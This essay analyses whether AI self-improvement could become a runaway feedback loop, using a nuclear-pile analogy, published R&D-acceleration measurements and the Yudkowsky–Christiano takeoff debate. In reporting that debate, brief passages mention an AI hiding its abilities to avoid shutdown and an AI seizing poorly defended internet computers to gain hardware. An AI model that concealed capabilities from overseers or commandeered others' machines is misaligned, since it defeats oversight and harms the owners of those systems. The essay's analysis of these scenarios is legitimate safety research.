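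The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is sensitive to how they calculate the price of compute. A different method lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold, though they describe the results as qualitatively similar.

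Good researchers can partly compensate for a shortage of chips by learning more from small experiments. If a company can learn what it needs from training runs a thousandth the size of its largest, it can do a thousand times as many with the same chips. However, shrinking experiments by a fixed factor raises the limit on how fast research can go only once. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small runs.

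Human labour can also be the scarce input if AI can do only some research tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* turns this into a second condition by using two returns. The first measures how quickly AI becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do, and is essentially the usual r. The second measures how quickly the remaining human tasks stop holding research back. Both must exceed 1 for explosive growth, so the smaller one determines whether it happens.

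The paper estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. To estimate the return on capability, it uses METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and the paper estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. After subtracting the part of this trend that came from more computing power, the paper estimates the return on capability at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

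In simulations that vary all the uncertain inputs, the efficiency condition holds 56% of the time, and both conditions hold 49% of the time. In this model, using r alone would therefore be only slightly less accurate. But the model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the chips needed for experiments and training. Automating more tasks doesn't supply those chips, so the result doesn't resolve the objection about experiments.

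### Many researchers at once

Doubling the neutrons in a pile doubles the fissions, but doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the research done, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The standard model of research accounts for this with an exponent, λ, on the number of researchers, but λ is the same for a team of ten as for a team of ten billion. With λ at 0.5, the model implies that about 2.8 billion times as many researchers would do a year's research in ten minutes.

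Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers is unlikely to speed up research without limit. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. AI research also has steps that must happen in order, since later parts of a training run depend on earlier ones and researchers have to learn from one another's results. They also couldn't test every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion versions to try.

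Trammell proposes that at any time there is a ceiling on how much research effort can usefully run in parallel, and that better tools for dividing and combining work raise it. If this ceiling limits research, an r above 1 is still necessary for progress to accelerate but no longer sufficient, because the ceiling must also rise fast enough. In the standard model with r at 1.2 and the ceiling already limiting research, the usual result soon returns if each 1% gain in software efficiency raises the ceiling by 1% or more. If the ceiling rises by between 0.83% and 1%, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. At 0.83% growth is steady, because 1.2 × 0.83 is about 1, and below that growth slows down.

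AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell thinks this could greatly increase how many can work together, but a one-time increase would only postpone the problem. He also points out that AI could speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers, for instance if each AI researcher becomes more intelligent. Copies of one model currently have the same biases, but developers may learn to make them think more differently from one another than human colleagues do.

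There is little direct evidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test from July 2026 in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Returns to human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, and the gains may have levelled off because the agents ran out of easy improvements rather than because parallel work was inefficient. Trammell suggests separating these explanations by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time.

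### Gains that depend on scale

Estimates of r also treat software efficiency as a single multiplier, on the assumption that an algorithm that halves the computing power needed to train a small model also halves it for a large one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) supported this assumption. It fitted several statistical models to historical data and concluded that steeper returns to scale had contributed a negligible amount to progress.

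The earlier work implied that software became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main innovations of that period and found that together they raised efficiency only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the innovations partly overlapped.

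They then compared Transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, the type of network that Transformers replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. All the innovations together give an extrapolated gain of about 3,360-fold at about 10²² computing operations, where the trend for notable models stood in 2023. Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

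The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest models had 29 million parameters, so a small error in the LSTM's trend would change the total considerably. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap. The study didn't test improvements in training data or cover progress after 2023.

If the finding holds, r depends on the scale at which someone measures it. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at perhaps 20-fold at a small scale of 10¹⁶ operations. With the same growth in research effort, that implies an r only 37% as high as the 3,360-fold gain does. r also depends on the baseline. They consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a technique that activates only part of the network at a time. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. If research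 effort doubled every year, r would be 0.7 with LSTMs as the baseline and zero with ordinary Transformers.

This matters most for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing. Real software is probably less extreme, but the number of chips could still matter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that scale-dependent progress may increase capability more for developers with larger computing budgets. In the standard model, by contrast, more chips speed up progress without changing r.

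A good reply to this is that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI working with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that suit it, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. We can't tell from historical data how well that search would go, because the leading companies have never had to rely on it.

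### Narrow gains and growth spurts

Each fission in a pile contributes to the same chain reaction, but an AI may become better at only some kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore get rapidly better at optimising code, where results are easy to check, while improving slowly at work that is harder to check. A loop strength above 1 would then correctly describe software efficiency, but not AI capability in general.

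Uneven progress can also end the acceleration itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider software that depends on two processes whose computing costs add up. Since efficiency is the inverse of cost,

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose that the first process costs 5 units and the second 95, and that AI can improve only the second. Let e be the second process's share of the total cost, initially 0.95. Making that process 1% more efficient makes the software as a whole e% more efficient. Suppose also that the direct effect of existing software on further improvements has a strength of 0.5, and that the path through AI capability would have a strength of 0.9 if AI could improve everything. Overall progress then accelerates if

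0.5 + 0.9e − (1 − e) > 1

The term (1 − e) appears because the second process matters less as it improves. The condition holds only while e is above about 0.79.

| Cost of first process | Cost of second process | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Loop strength (threshold 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 100 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 1.9 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 3.5 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 16.9 | 5.9 | 0.84 |
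| 5 | 5.9 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 0.53 |

Progress accelerates until the software is about four times as efficient, and then slows. Even if the second process comes to need no resources, overall efficiency can't rise more than 20-fold. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt, and think spurts are likely because AI will almost certainly help with some parts of model training more than others. An individual process can also reach a limit. For example, chip-level code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

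Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making models run faster, and least with new architectures, which take many resources to test. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers produced 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale, so the work that has mattered most may be the hardest to automate. However, a spurt in one process could last long enough for AI to begin improving the other. Cunningham and colleagues also note that a narrow system might discover something with wide effects, such as an algorithm that learns from far less data.

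### The choice of measure

Physicists can count neutrons, but AI capability has no agreed unit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses chess to show why this matters. Chess engines have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. An engine that gains 100 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 each year, so the same progress is linear in Elo and exponential in playing strength.

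The choice of scale can even move progress across the threshold. Suppose a measure starts at 1 and grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, so its growth rate is rising. Its natural logarithm is about 0.10 after the first month, 0.28 after the second and 0.54 after the third. The logarithm grows by about 190% in the second month and about 95% in the third, so on this scale the growth rate is falling.

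Taking logarithms doesn't change whether a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, since its logarithm becomes infinite at the same moment. But no measurement over a limited range can settle that question. If software improves at a rate f(A) when its level is A, and feedback is instant, the time it takes to reach infinity is

t = ∫ dA / f(A), from the current level to infinity

The answer depends on every future level of A, whereas an elasticity describes only the current level. If the monthly growth rates above kept rising by ten percentage points, the elasticity would stay above 1, but the measure would still be finite at every date.

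An elasticity below 1 is equally inconclusive. Suppose A starts at 1 and improves at a rate of A^0.8 per year until it reaches 1,000, which takes about 15 years. Throughout that time, the elasticity is 0.8 and percentage growth slows. If the rate then becomes proportional to A², A reaches infinity about four years later. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, but recommends also looking at how the elasticity has been changing.

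Some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. An AI that never fails has an infinite average time between failures, but its success rate has merely reached 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this, and could become infinite while AI still lacks abilities such as continual learning. This is a reason to be cautious about the return of 3.45 on capability, which relies on the horizon's growth.

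Cunningham and colleagues' calculation avoids part of this problem. If they doubled the scale of their capability index, each point would represent half as much extra research effort, but a given gain in software efficiency would add twice as many points, so the loop strength would be the same. The measure of software efficiency doesn't cancel out this way, so they still have to choose a baseline and a scale for it.

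### A threshold that drifts

A threshold is still meaningful if the returns to AI research change over time. A reactor's k also changes as the fuel burns and the reactor heats up. Operators don't need a permanent value for k because they keep measuring whether it is above or below 1 and which way it is moving, and adjust the control rods in response.

The loop strength in AI research can work the same way. It describes the present, and Cunningham and colleagues consider even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration important. A local value can also cover several kinds of research, since linked feedback loops have a single dominant eigenvalue. Anyone who reports such a value has to say which inputs are fixed, what baseline and scale the software measure uses, and which capabilities count. Whether growth is currently speeding up is then a well-defined question.

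In practice, the answer can change faster than most estimates can show. An operator can measure k again within minutes, but most estimates of r average over several years. In the example of the two processes, the loop strength falls from 1.31 to 0.84 while software becomes about six times as efficient. If software improved tenfold a year, as Ho estimates it has recently, that would take about nine months.

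## Whether AI progress is quiet below its threshold

A subcritical pile gives warning of criticality only if it contains a neutron source and someone is watching a neutron counter. In AI research, human researchers are the equivalent of the neutron source, because they produce ideas whether or not AI helps them. If AI multiplies their work, research should speed up well before AI can continue it without them.

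### Partial automation and the formula for a pile

Suppose that AI does a share f of all research work and takes almost no time over it, while humans do the rest. If the humans produce S units of research a year and the total is N, then S = (1 − f)N, so

N = S / (1 − f)

Research runs 1/(1 − f) times as fast as it would with the same humans and no AI, which is the formula for subcritical multiplication with f in place of k. It runs twice as fast when f is 0.5, ten times as fast at 0.9, and a hundred times as fast at 0.99. As in a nuclear pile, most of the rise comes as f nears 1, but progress before then is not quiet, since automating half the work already doubles the pace.

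In the formula, f is AI's share of all the work, which can be much lower than its share of one visible activity. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI writes 90% of the code, f is 0.45 and research runs 1.8 times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if the other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. In this example, instant coding would only double output.

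As f approaches 1, the parallel with a pile breaks down, because AI takes time too. If AI does its share 20 times as fast as humans would, the work takes (1 − f) + f/20 of the original time, and the speed no longer becomes infinite:

| f | Speed if AI takes no time | Speed if AI is 20 times as fast as humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 16.8 |
| 1 | infinite | 20 |

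Automating the last 1% of the work then raises the speed only from 16.8 to 20. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* similarly argues that a breakthrough will need only 0.001 hours of human labour before it needs none, so removing the humans completely won't make a huge difference.

A more basic mismatch is also that a k of 1 means a chain reaction sustains itself, while an f of 1 means only that research no longer needs human labour. Whether progress then accelerates depends on the returns to research, so AI could reach its equivalent of a k of 1 before or after full automation.

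Even f is hard to measure once AI makes some tasks easier, because researchers then do more of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents therefore did 76% of all the hours worked, and using that share as f in the formula would give a fourfold speed-up. OpenAI does not claim such a speed-up, and it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

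### Christiano's precursors and Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that weaker feedback loops would come before stronger ones, so AI would speed up AI research slightly, then significantly, then radically. He expected the early stages to show in the world economy, with output doubling over a full four-year period before the first one-year doubling began. World output now grows about 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of 19% a year.

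In the 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano applied the argument to AI research. At some point humans and AI together would improve AI twice as fast as before. The next doubling of speed might take only six months, and the one after that three. This growth would be explosive, but the first doubling would be easy to see.

Yudkowsky replied that simple models of self-improvement don't behave like this, and that k values of 0.999 and 1.001 produce hugely different results. He accepted that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI that is great at it, but disputed how long before. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time by evolutionary standards. For AI, he thought the equivalent might be a month, or possibly an hour.

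Yudkowsky is right that a pile below criticality isn't useful, but wrong that its progress isn't visible. At a k of 0.999, a pile multiplies its neutron source a thousandfold, which is measurable, but may still produce almost no power. Visibility and usefulness are harder to separate in AI, because AI companies want their models to speed up research. A feedback loop strong enough to measure is therefore already useful, at least inside the company.

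But it might not be useful to anyone else. Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep many capable systems out of the economy, so people might still be unable to buy a self-driving car when far more dangerous AI arrived. This is a good reason to watch the pace of research rather than world output, since a laboratory needs little permission to use its own models. He also thought that an AI might hide its abilities if it expected people to shut it down. That would make measurements inside a laboratory unreliable too, and a nuclear pile has no equivalent behavior.

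Christiano did allow for one case in which AI progress could be quiet before a takeoff. He thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI for AI research and later started using it. The equivalent in Chicago was the cadmium that held k down while the crews added layers.

Revenue is a rough test of whether AI shows up in output. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. This growth isn't quiet, but its acceleration need not mean that any single company was accelerating. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose. For example, if one company starts with revenue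 of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

### How much warning the steps would give

The disagreement is partly about how much research each improvement in AI automates. Suppose that r, the return to research, is 1 and that a speed-up from AI counts as an equal rise in research effort. Progress then accelerates by itself only if research effort at least doubles each time software efficiency doubles.

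If each doubling of software efficiency lets AI take over another 10% of the original research work, the first doubling raises research speed from 1 to 1.11 and the second raises it to 1.25. Speed does not double in a single step until f goes from 0.8 to 0.9. By then, research is already running five times as fast as it would without AI. Larger steps give less warning:

| Share of the original work automated per doubling of software | Research speed just before self-sustaining acceleration |
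|---|---|
| 10% | 5 times |
| 25% | 2 times |
| 50% | No speed-up yet |

Christiano's view fits the first row and Yudkowsky's the last. *Astral Codex Ten* mostly sides with Christiano here. It supposes that interns do much of the work in some laboratories but need a brilliant professor for certain problems, so there must be levels of ability at which AI could do two-thirds of the research but not all of it. The last row holds only if AI improves past these levels almost at once.

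Even if the approach to the threshold comes in small, easily seen steps, it may be over within a year. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, it doubles every 3.6 months. In the 10% case, research would then go from twice to five times its original speed in about eleven months.

### Burtsev's scenarios

Christiano has also suggested that k could exceed 1 well before any takeoff, while progress is still slow but accelerating. Burtsev's simulations include a threshold crossing that is even harder to notice. They measure capability, x, on a scale from 0 for today's AI to 1 for the limit of current research methods, with general AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8.

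The scenarios differ only in a, which is how strongly better AI could speed up later research. The share of this effect that reaches the next system, χ, starts at a half and rises towards 1, while improvements get harder to find. The reproduction number is

R_AI = aχ(1 − x) / 2

It rises at first because χ grows, and later falls because little room for improvement remains. The table gives its highest value in each scenario, calculated from this formula, along with the times Burtsev reports.

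| Scenario | a | Highest R_AI | Years to general AI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly supercritical | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Even in the smooth scaling scenario, where feedback never comes near the threshold, general AI arrives about 2.7 years earlier. In the weakly supercritical scenario, the time to general AI nearly halves, although R_AI only just exceeds 1 and falls below it again well before general AI arrives.

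Nobody watching the pace of progress would notice that crossing. In the model's equations, ignoring the half-year feedback delay, R_AI stays above 1 for about four and a half years, during which the pace rises by less than 2%. The main visible effect of the feedback is that an expected slowdown doesn't happen. The pace stays within 10% of its starting value, whereas without feedback it would have fallen by three-quarters by the time AI reached the general-AI mark.

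The rapid scenario cuts the interval between general AI and superintelligence from 72 years to less than half a year, but it does not start quietly. Its R_AI starts at 3.75, so the simulation never crosses the threshold from below. Progress toward general AI averages more than five times the no-feedback pace for four and a half years. People would have plenty of evidence that progress was unusually fast, though perhaps not of how soon superintelligence would follow general AI.

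All of these parameters are illustrative. Burtsev chose the values of a to produce different kinds of behaviour, and no direct measurements constrain them. The 24-year baseline comes from expert surveys whose central estimates for general AI are around 2050.

### Measurements from 2026

AI companies began to publish measurements of automated research in 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the main figures from OpenAI's second report, released in November. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

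These are percentages of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they aren't values of f. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, in which case part of the rise could come from better choices of task rather than better agents. Between August and mid-October, success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

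The amount of AI work has grown much faster than the success rates. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which implies that the share was at most 1% at the start. Growth from such a small base can have little effect on the total. If f rose a hundredfold from 0.001 to 0.1, research would run only 11% faster. Spending has kept rising. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, though EconoTimes notes that part of the increase may come from a switch to more expensive models.

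A survey question in the November report comes closer to measuring the benefit. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. Taken literally, 60% of the staff with agents would get as much done as the full staff without them, which is a speed-up of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and an f of 0.4. But the choice was hypothetical, and people are poor judges of such gains. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's survey of its own staff for its small sample and the way it framed the questions, and cited earlier METR research showing that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. The gains of 1.4-fold to twofold in METR's own survey of technical workers are also self-reported.

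The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a different measure for Anthropic. It reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure weights tasks by how long they would take a human, so it is closer to f than a count of tasks would be. But it leaves out smaller contributions and the time people spend supervising, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings.

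The best evidence on the resulting pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate, which is that Anthropic's models have improved on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

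METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which would mean AI alone accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7. OpenAI's headcount question gave the same figure, but the match is probably a coincidence, since the two numbers come from different companies and measure different things. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

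Research judgement still seems to come mainly from humans. According to The Rundown AI, the people OpenAI interviewed for its November report criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". For a sample of the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited humans, but they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in ideas.

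The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its AI timelines in November, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. The group now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

Progress at one leading company has probably sped up substantially while humans still do much of the research, so the approach to full automation is not quiet. It is less certain that this speedup happened below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point of capability raised research productivity by about 9%, below their threshold of about 15%, but they also found that the gain was rising. If their estimate is right, AI research has visibly sped up while still subcritical, but if it is too low, AI research may have crossed the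 threshold without anyone identifying it.

### An inverse plot for AI research

Reactor operators find the critical point by plotting the reciprocal of the neutron count, which falls to zero at criticality. The nearest equivalent for AI research would be the reciprocal of the speed-up, which equals the human share of the work, 1 − f. If three successive generations of models made research run 1.25, 1.67 and 2.5 times as fast, the reciprocals would be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. A straight line through them would reach zero two generations after the third.

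On this plot, zero marks full automation rather than self-sustaining acceleration. The line would level off above zero, because AI's share of the work takes time too. In a pile, the line's height shows the distance to the threshold, but in AI research the important quantity is how quickly the human share is shrinking.

If r is 1, the human share has to halve each time software efficiency doubles for the loop to reach its threshold. A fall from 0.6 to 0.5 over one doubling makes research 20% faster but leaves the loop below the threshold, while a fall from 0.1 to 0.04 puts it above. A more useful plot would show halvings of the human share against doublings of software efficiency. A slope steeper than one would then mean that progress was accelerating by itself, or steeper than one half if r is 2. Fermi could find his critical layer without knowing k, but researchers would need a reliable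 value of r to know which slope to look for.

The pace of progress at one time doesn't show this slope. In the simple formula, a speed-up of 2 means that f is 0.5, whether the human share is falling quickly or has stopped falling. Public debate has nevertheless focused on the twofold figure. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, while METR used the private version to calculate that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Whether the factor is 1.97 or 2 may matter for a company's safety commitments, but it doesn't show whether the feedback loop has crossed its threshold.

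Acceleration is not enough either, because it can have other causes. Matheus Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster in 2024, at least 18 months before he thinks coding tools sped up any researcher at an AI company. He suggests companies were scaling up new, more expensive methods from a very low starting point, which would produce only a temporary acceleration. METR likewise thinks factors other than AI influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

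Fermi faced a similar problem because adding uranium to his pile also added neutrons from the source, so he corrected for the effect of size before he drew his line. AI researchers would have to correct for growth in staff and computing power and then measure how much each new model adds to research. Burtsev argues that the most informative sign would be each gain in AI's research ability producing the next one more effectively. Detecting this over several half-year cycles would take years, unless the cycles get shorter.

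AI companies already have some of the necessary measurements. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help competitors. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Without such data, outsiders can see that progress has sped up, but they can't track how close it is to sustaining itself.

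## Self-improvement that raises its own multiplication factor

In 2021, Yudkowsky told Christiano that k values of 0.999 and 1.001 produce hugely different results, and a commenter on the exchange objected to the example. A pile has two variables: the amount of uranium, which determines k, and the number of neutrons, which can run away. The number of neutrons doesn't affect k, so it doesn't affect whether the reaction will eventually run away. The simplest models of self-improvement have only one variable, intelligence, which produces more intelligence, and they have nothing that corresponds to the uranium.

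In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe Fermi as increasing the factor inside an exponential process by stacking more bricks. People built the Chicago pile and supplied its uranium, with no help from the chain reaction. But an AI that does AI research works on what determines how good its next research will be, so its multiplication factor may change as it improves.

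The objection holds for the simplest models but is too strong for AI research as a whole. For example, in Burtsev's model, a laboratory could cross the threshold by getting better at testing and adopting its AI's ideas, even if the AI stayed the same. The laboratory's process for doing this is something like the arrangement of bricks in a reactor, except that the AI can help change it.

### Growth with a fixed and a rising k

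If n is the number of neutrons and ℓ is the generation time, a pile with a fixed k follows

dn/dt = (k − 1)n / ℓ

This gives exponential growth. For example, let ℓ be one month, k be 1.1 and n start at 1. Then n doubles about every seven months, however large it gets.

Now suppose that k rises with n, so that k = 1 + 0.1n. It is again 1.1 at the start, but it reaches 1.2 when n is 2 and 2 when n is 10. The equation becomes

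dn/dt = 0.1n², so n = 1 / (1 − 0.1t)

and n is infinite after ten months.

If k rises more slowly, growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord illustrates this with a quantity A that grows at the rate A × log(A). A similar rule for the pile is k = 1 + 0.1(1 + ln n), which adds about 0.07 to k each time n doubles. The table compares the three cases.

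| Month | k fixed at 1.1 | k = 1 + 0.1(1 + ln n) | k = 1 + 0.1n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.4 | 595 | – |
| 30 | 20 | 194 million | – |

Most economic models of AI leave out the middle case because they make progress proportional to some power of A, and any power above 1 leads to infinity. Ord accepts that the middle case is a narrow zone between the other two, but argues that it looks wildly improbable only to someone who already assumes a power law. The infinity in the last column also depends on instant feedback.

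### Fire as an alternative

The commenter suggested that fire might be a better analogy, because either there is enough heat to sustain the reaction or there isn't. A growing fire produces more heat, and the amount of heat determines whether it keeps growing. A match held to a log usually goes out without lighting it, because heat escapes faster than the wood can replace it, but a bigger flame can light the same log.

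A small change to the equation reproduces this. Let k = 0.9 + 0.1n, so that k is 1 when n is 1. If n starts at 0.9, it shrinks, which lowers k further, and after two years n is about 0.45. If n starts at 1.1, it grows, which raises k, and n reaches infinity in about two years. In a pile with a fixed k, adding neutrons would not change whether n grows or shrinks.

Fire is therefore a good analogy for the idea that AI takes off once it reaches a certain level of ability. But the standard model of research has no such level, because whether progress accelerates depends on r, which stays the same however good the software is. There would be an ignition point only if r rose as AI improved, or if AI took over more of the research.

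As an analogy, fire also shares some of the pile's faults. Its spread depends on the condition and arrangement of its fuel, so a flame that lights dry kindling may not light a thick, damp log. A fire that is too cool goes out, whereas software keeps its earlier improvements even when progress slows. A fire also uses up its wood without making the remaining wood burn more easily.

### Yudkowsky's argument about recursion

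Yudkowsky had himself argued in 2008 that self-improvement would change the shape of the growth curve. In two further posts from his debate with Hanson, he compared it with processes in which what drives the improvement stays the same. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors at a roughly steady or accelerating pace. Human brains, which have stayed much the same, then increased knowledge at a roughly exponential pace or faster. A self-improving AI would also improve its own ability to make improvements.

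Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. At 10% a year, an investor who sets the interest aside has four times the original sum after 30 years, while one who reinvests it continuously has 20 times. He thought reinvestment should also change a curve that is already exponential. Computer chips had improved exponentially while human researchers stayed the same, so he thought it would be "really odd" if the pace remained exponential once the improving computers did the research. He expected progress either to peter out or to go "FOOM", his word for a sudden explosion, because a gentle takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

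Yudkowsky did not think that every program that works on itself would cause an intelligence explosion. One of his examples is an optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster and can also process its own code. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster, and each gain in speed lets it find another gain one-fifth as large. Then k, the equivalent of the pile's multiplication factor, is 0.2, and the total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, but never exceeds 25%.

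A more ambitious example was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. It used rules of thumb to solve problems and could rewrite its rules, including the rules for rewriting rules. EURISKO became champion of the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But it eventually ran out of improvements, even though Lenat helped it discard bad rules. Its new rules evidently did too little to help it find better ones.

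Yudkowsky also suggested that a slowly improving AI could add uranium to its own pile by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. Each later improvement would then run on far more hardware, which he thought could make the AI supercritical. In the standard model it would not, because extra computing power leaves r unchanged, but it could if a shortage of chips had been holding back the AI's research.

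The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a gentle takeoff needs exactly the right returns. One reader objected that if Yudkowsky couldn't predict the path of a takeoff, he couldn't rule out one that lasted six months. Yudkowsky replied that predicting an asteroid's path is a different problem from estimating the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit Earth. This is a fair distinction, but the keyhole may be quite wide. In the standard model with β at 0.5, any r between about 0.78 and 1.22 keeps the tenth doubling of software efficiency between half and twice as long as the first. That covers nearly a third of Forethought's range for r on fixed hardware, 0.5 to 2. (Whether such a takeoff would feel gentle depends on how long the first doubling takes.)

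### Objections in "Why AI may not foom"

*Why AI may not foom*, an essay from 2013, objects to both the chain reaction analogy and Yudkowsky's argument about recursion. The reaction in Fermi's pile doubled in minutes, but that doesn't indicate how long an AI would take. The essay also questions whether insights either die out or multiply without limit, because people who have no immediate insight into a problem can often solve it by a slower search. An AI could presumably do the same.

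Yudkowsky had written of folding "a whole chain of differential equations" in on itself, but the essay could find only one equation, for ordinary exponential growth. Bank balances grow exponentially too, slowly enough for people to manage. The essay therefore tries to supply the missing equations. It supposes that an AI has cognitive ability c and knowledge m about how to think and learn, and that each grows in proportion to both:

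dc/dt = pcm and dm/dt = qcm

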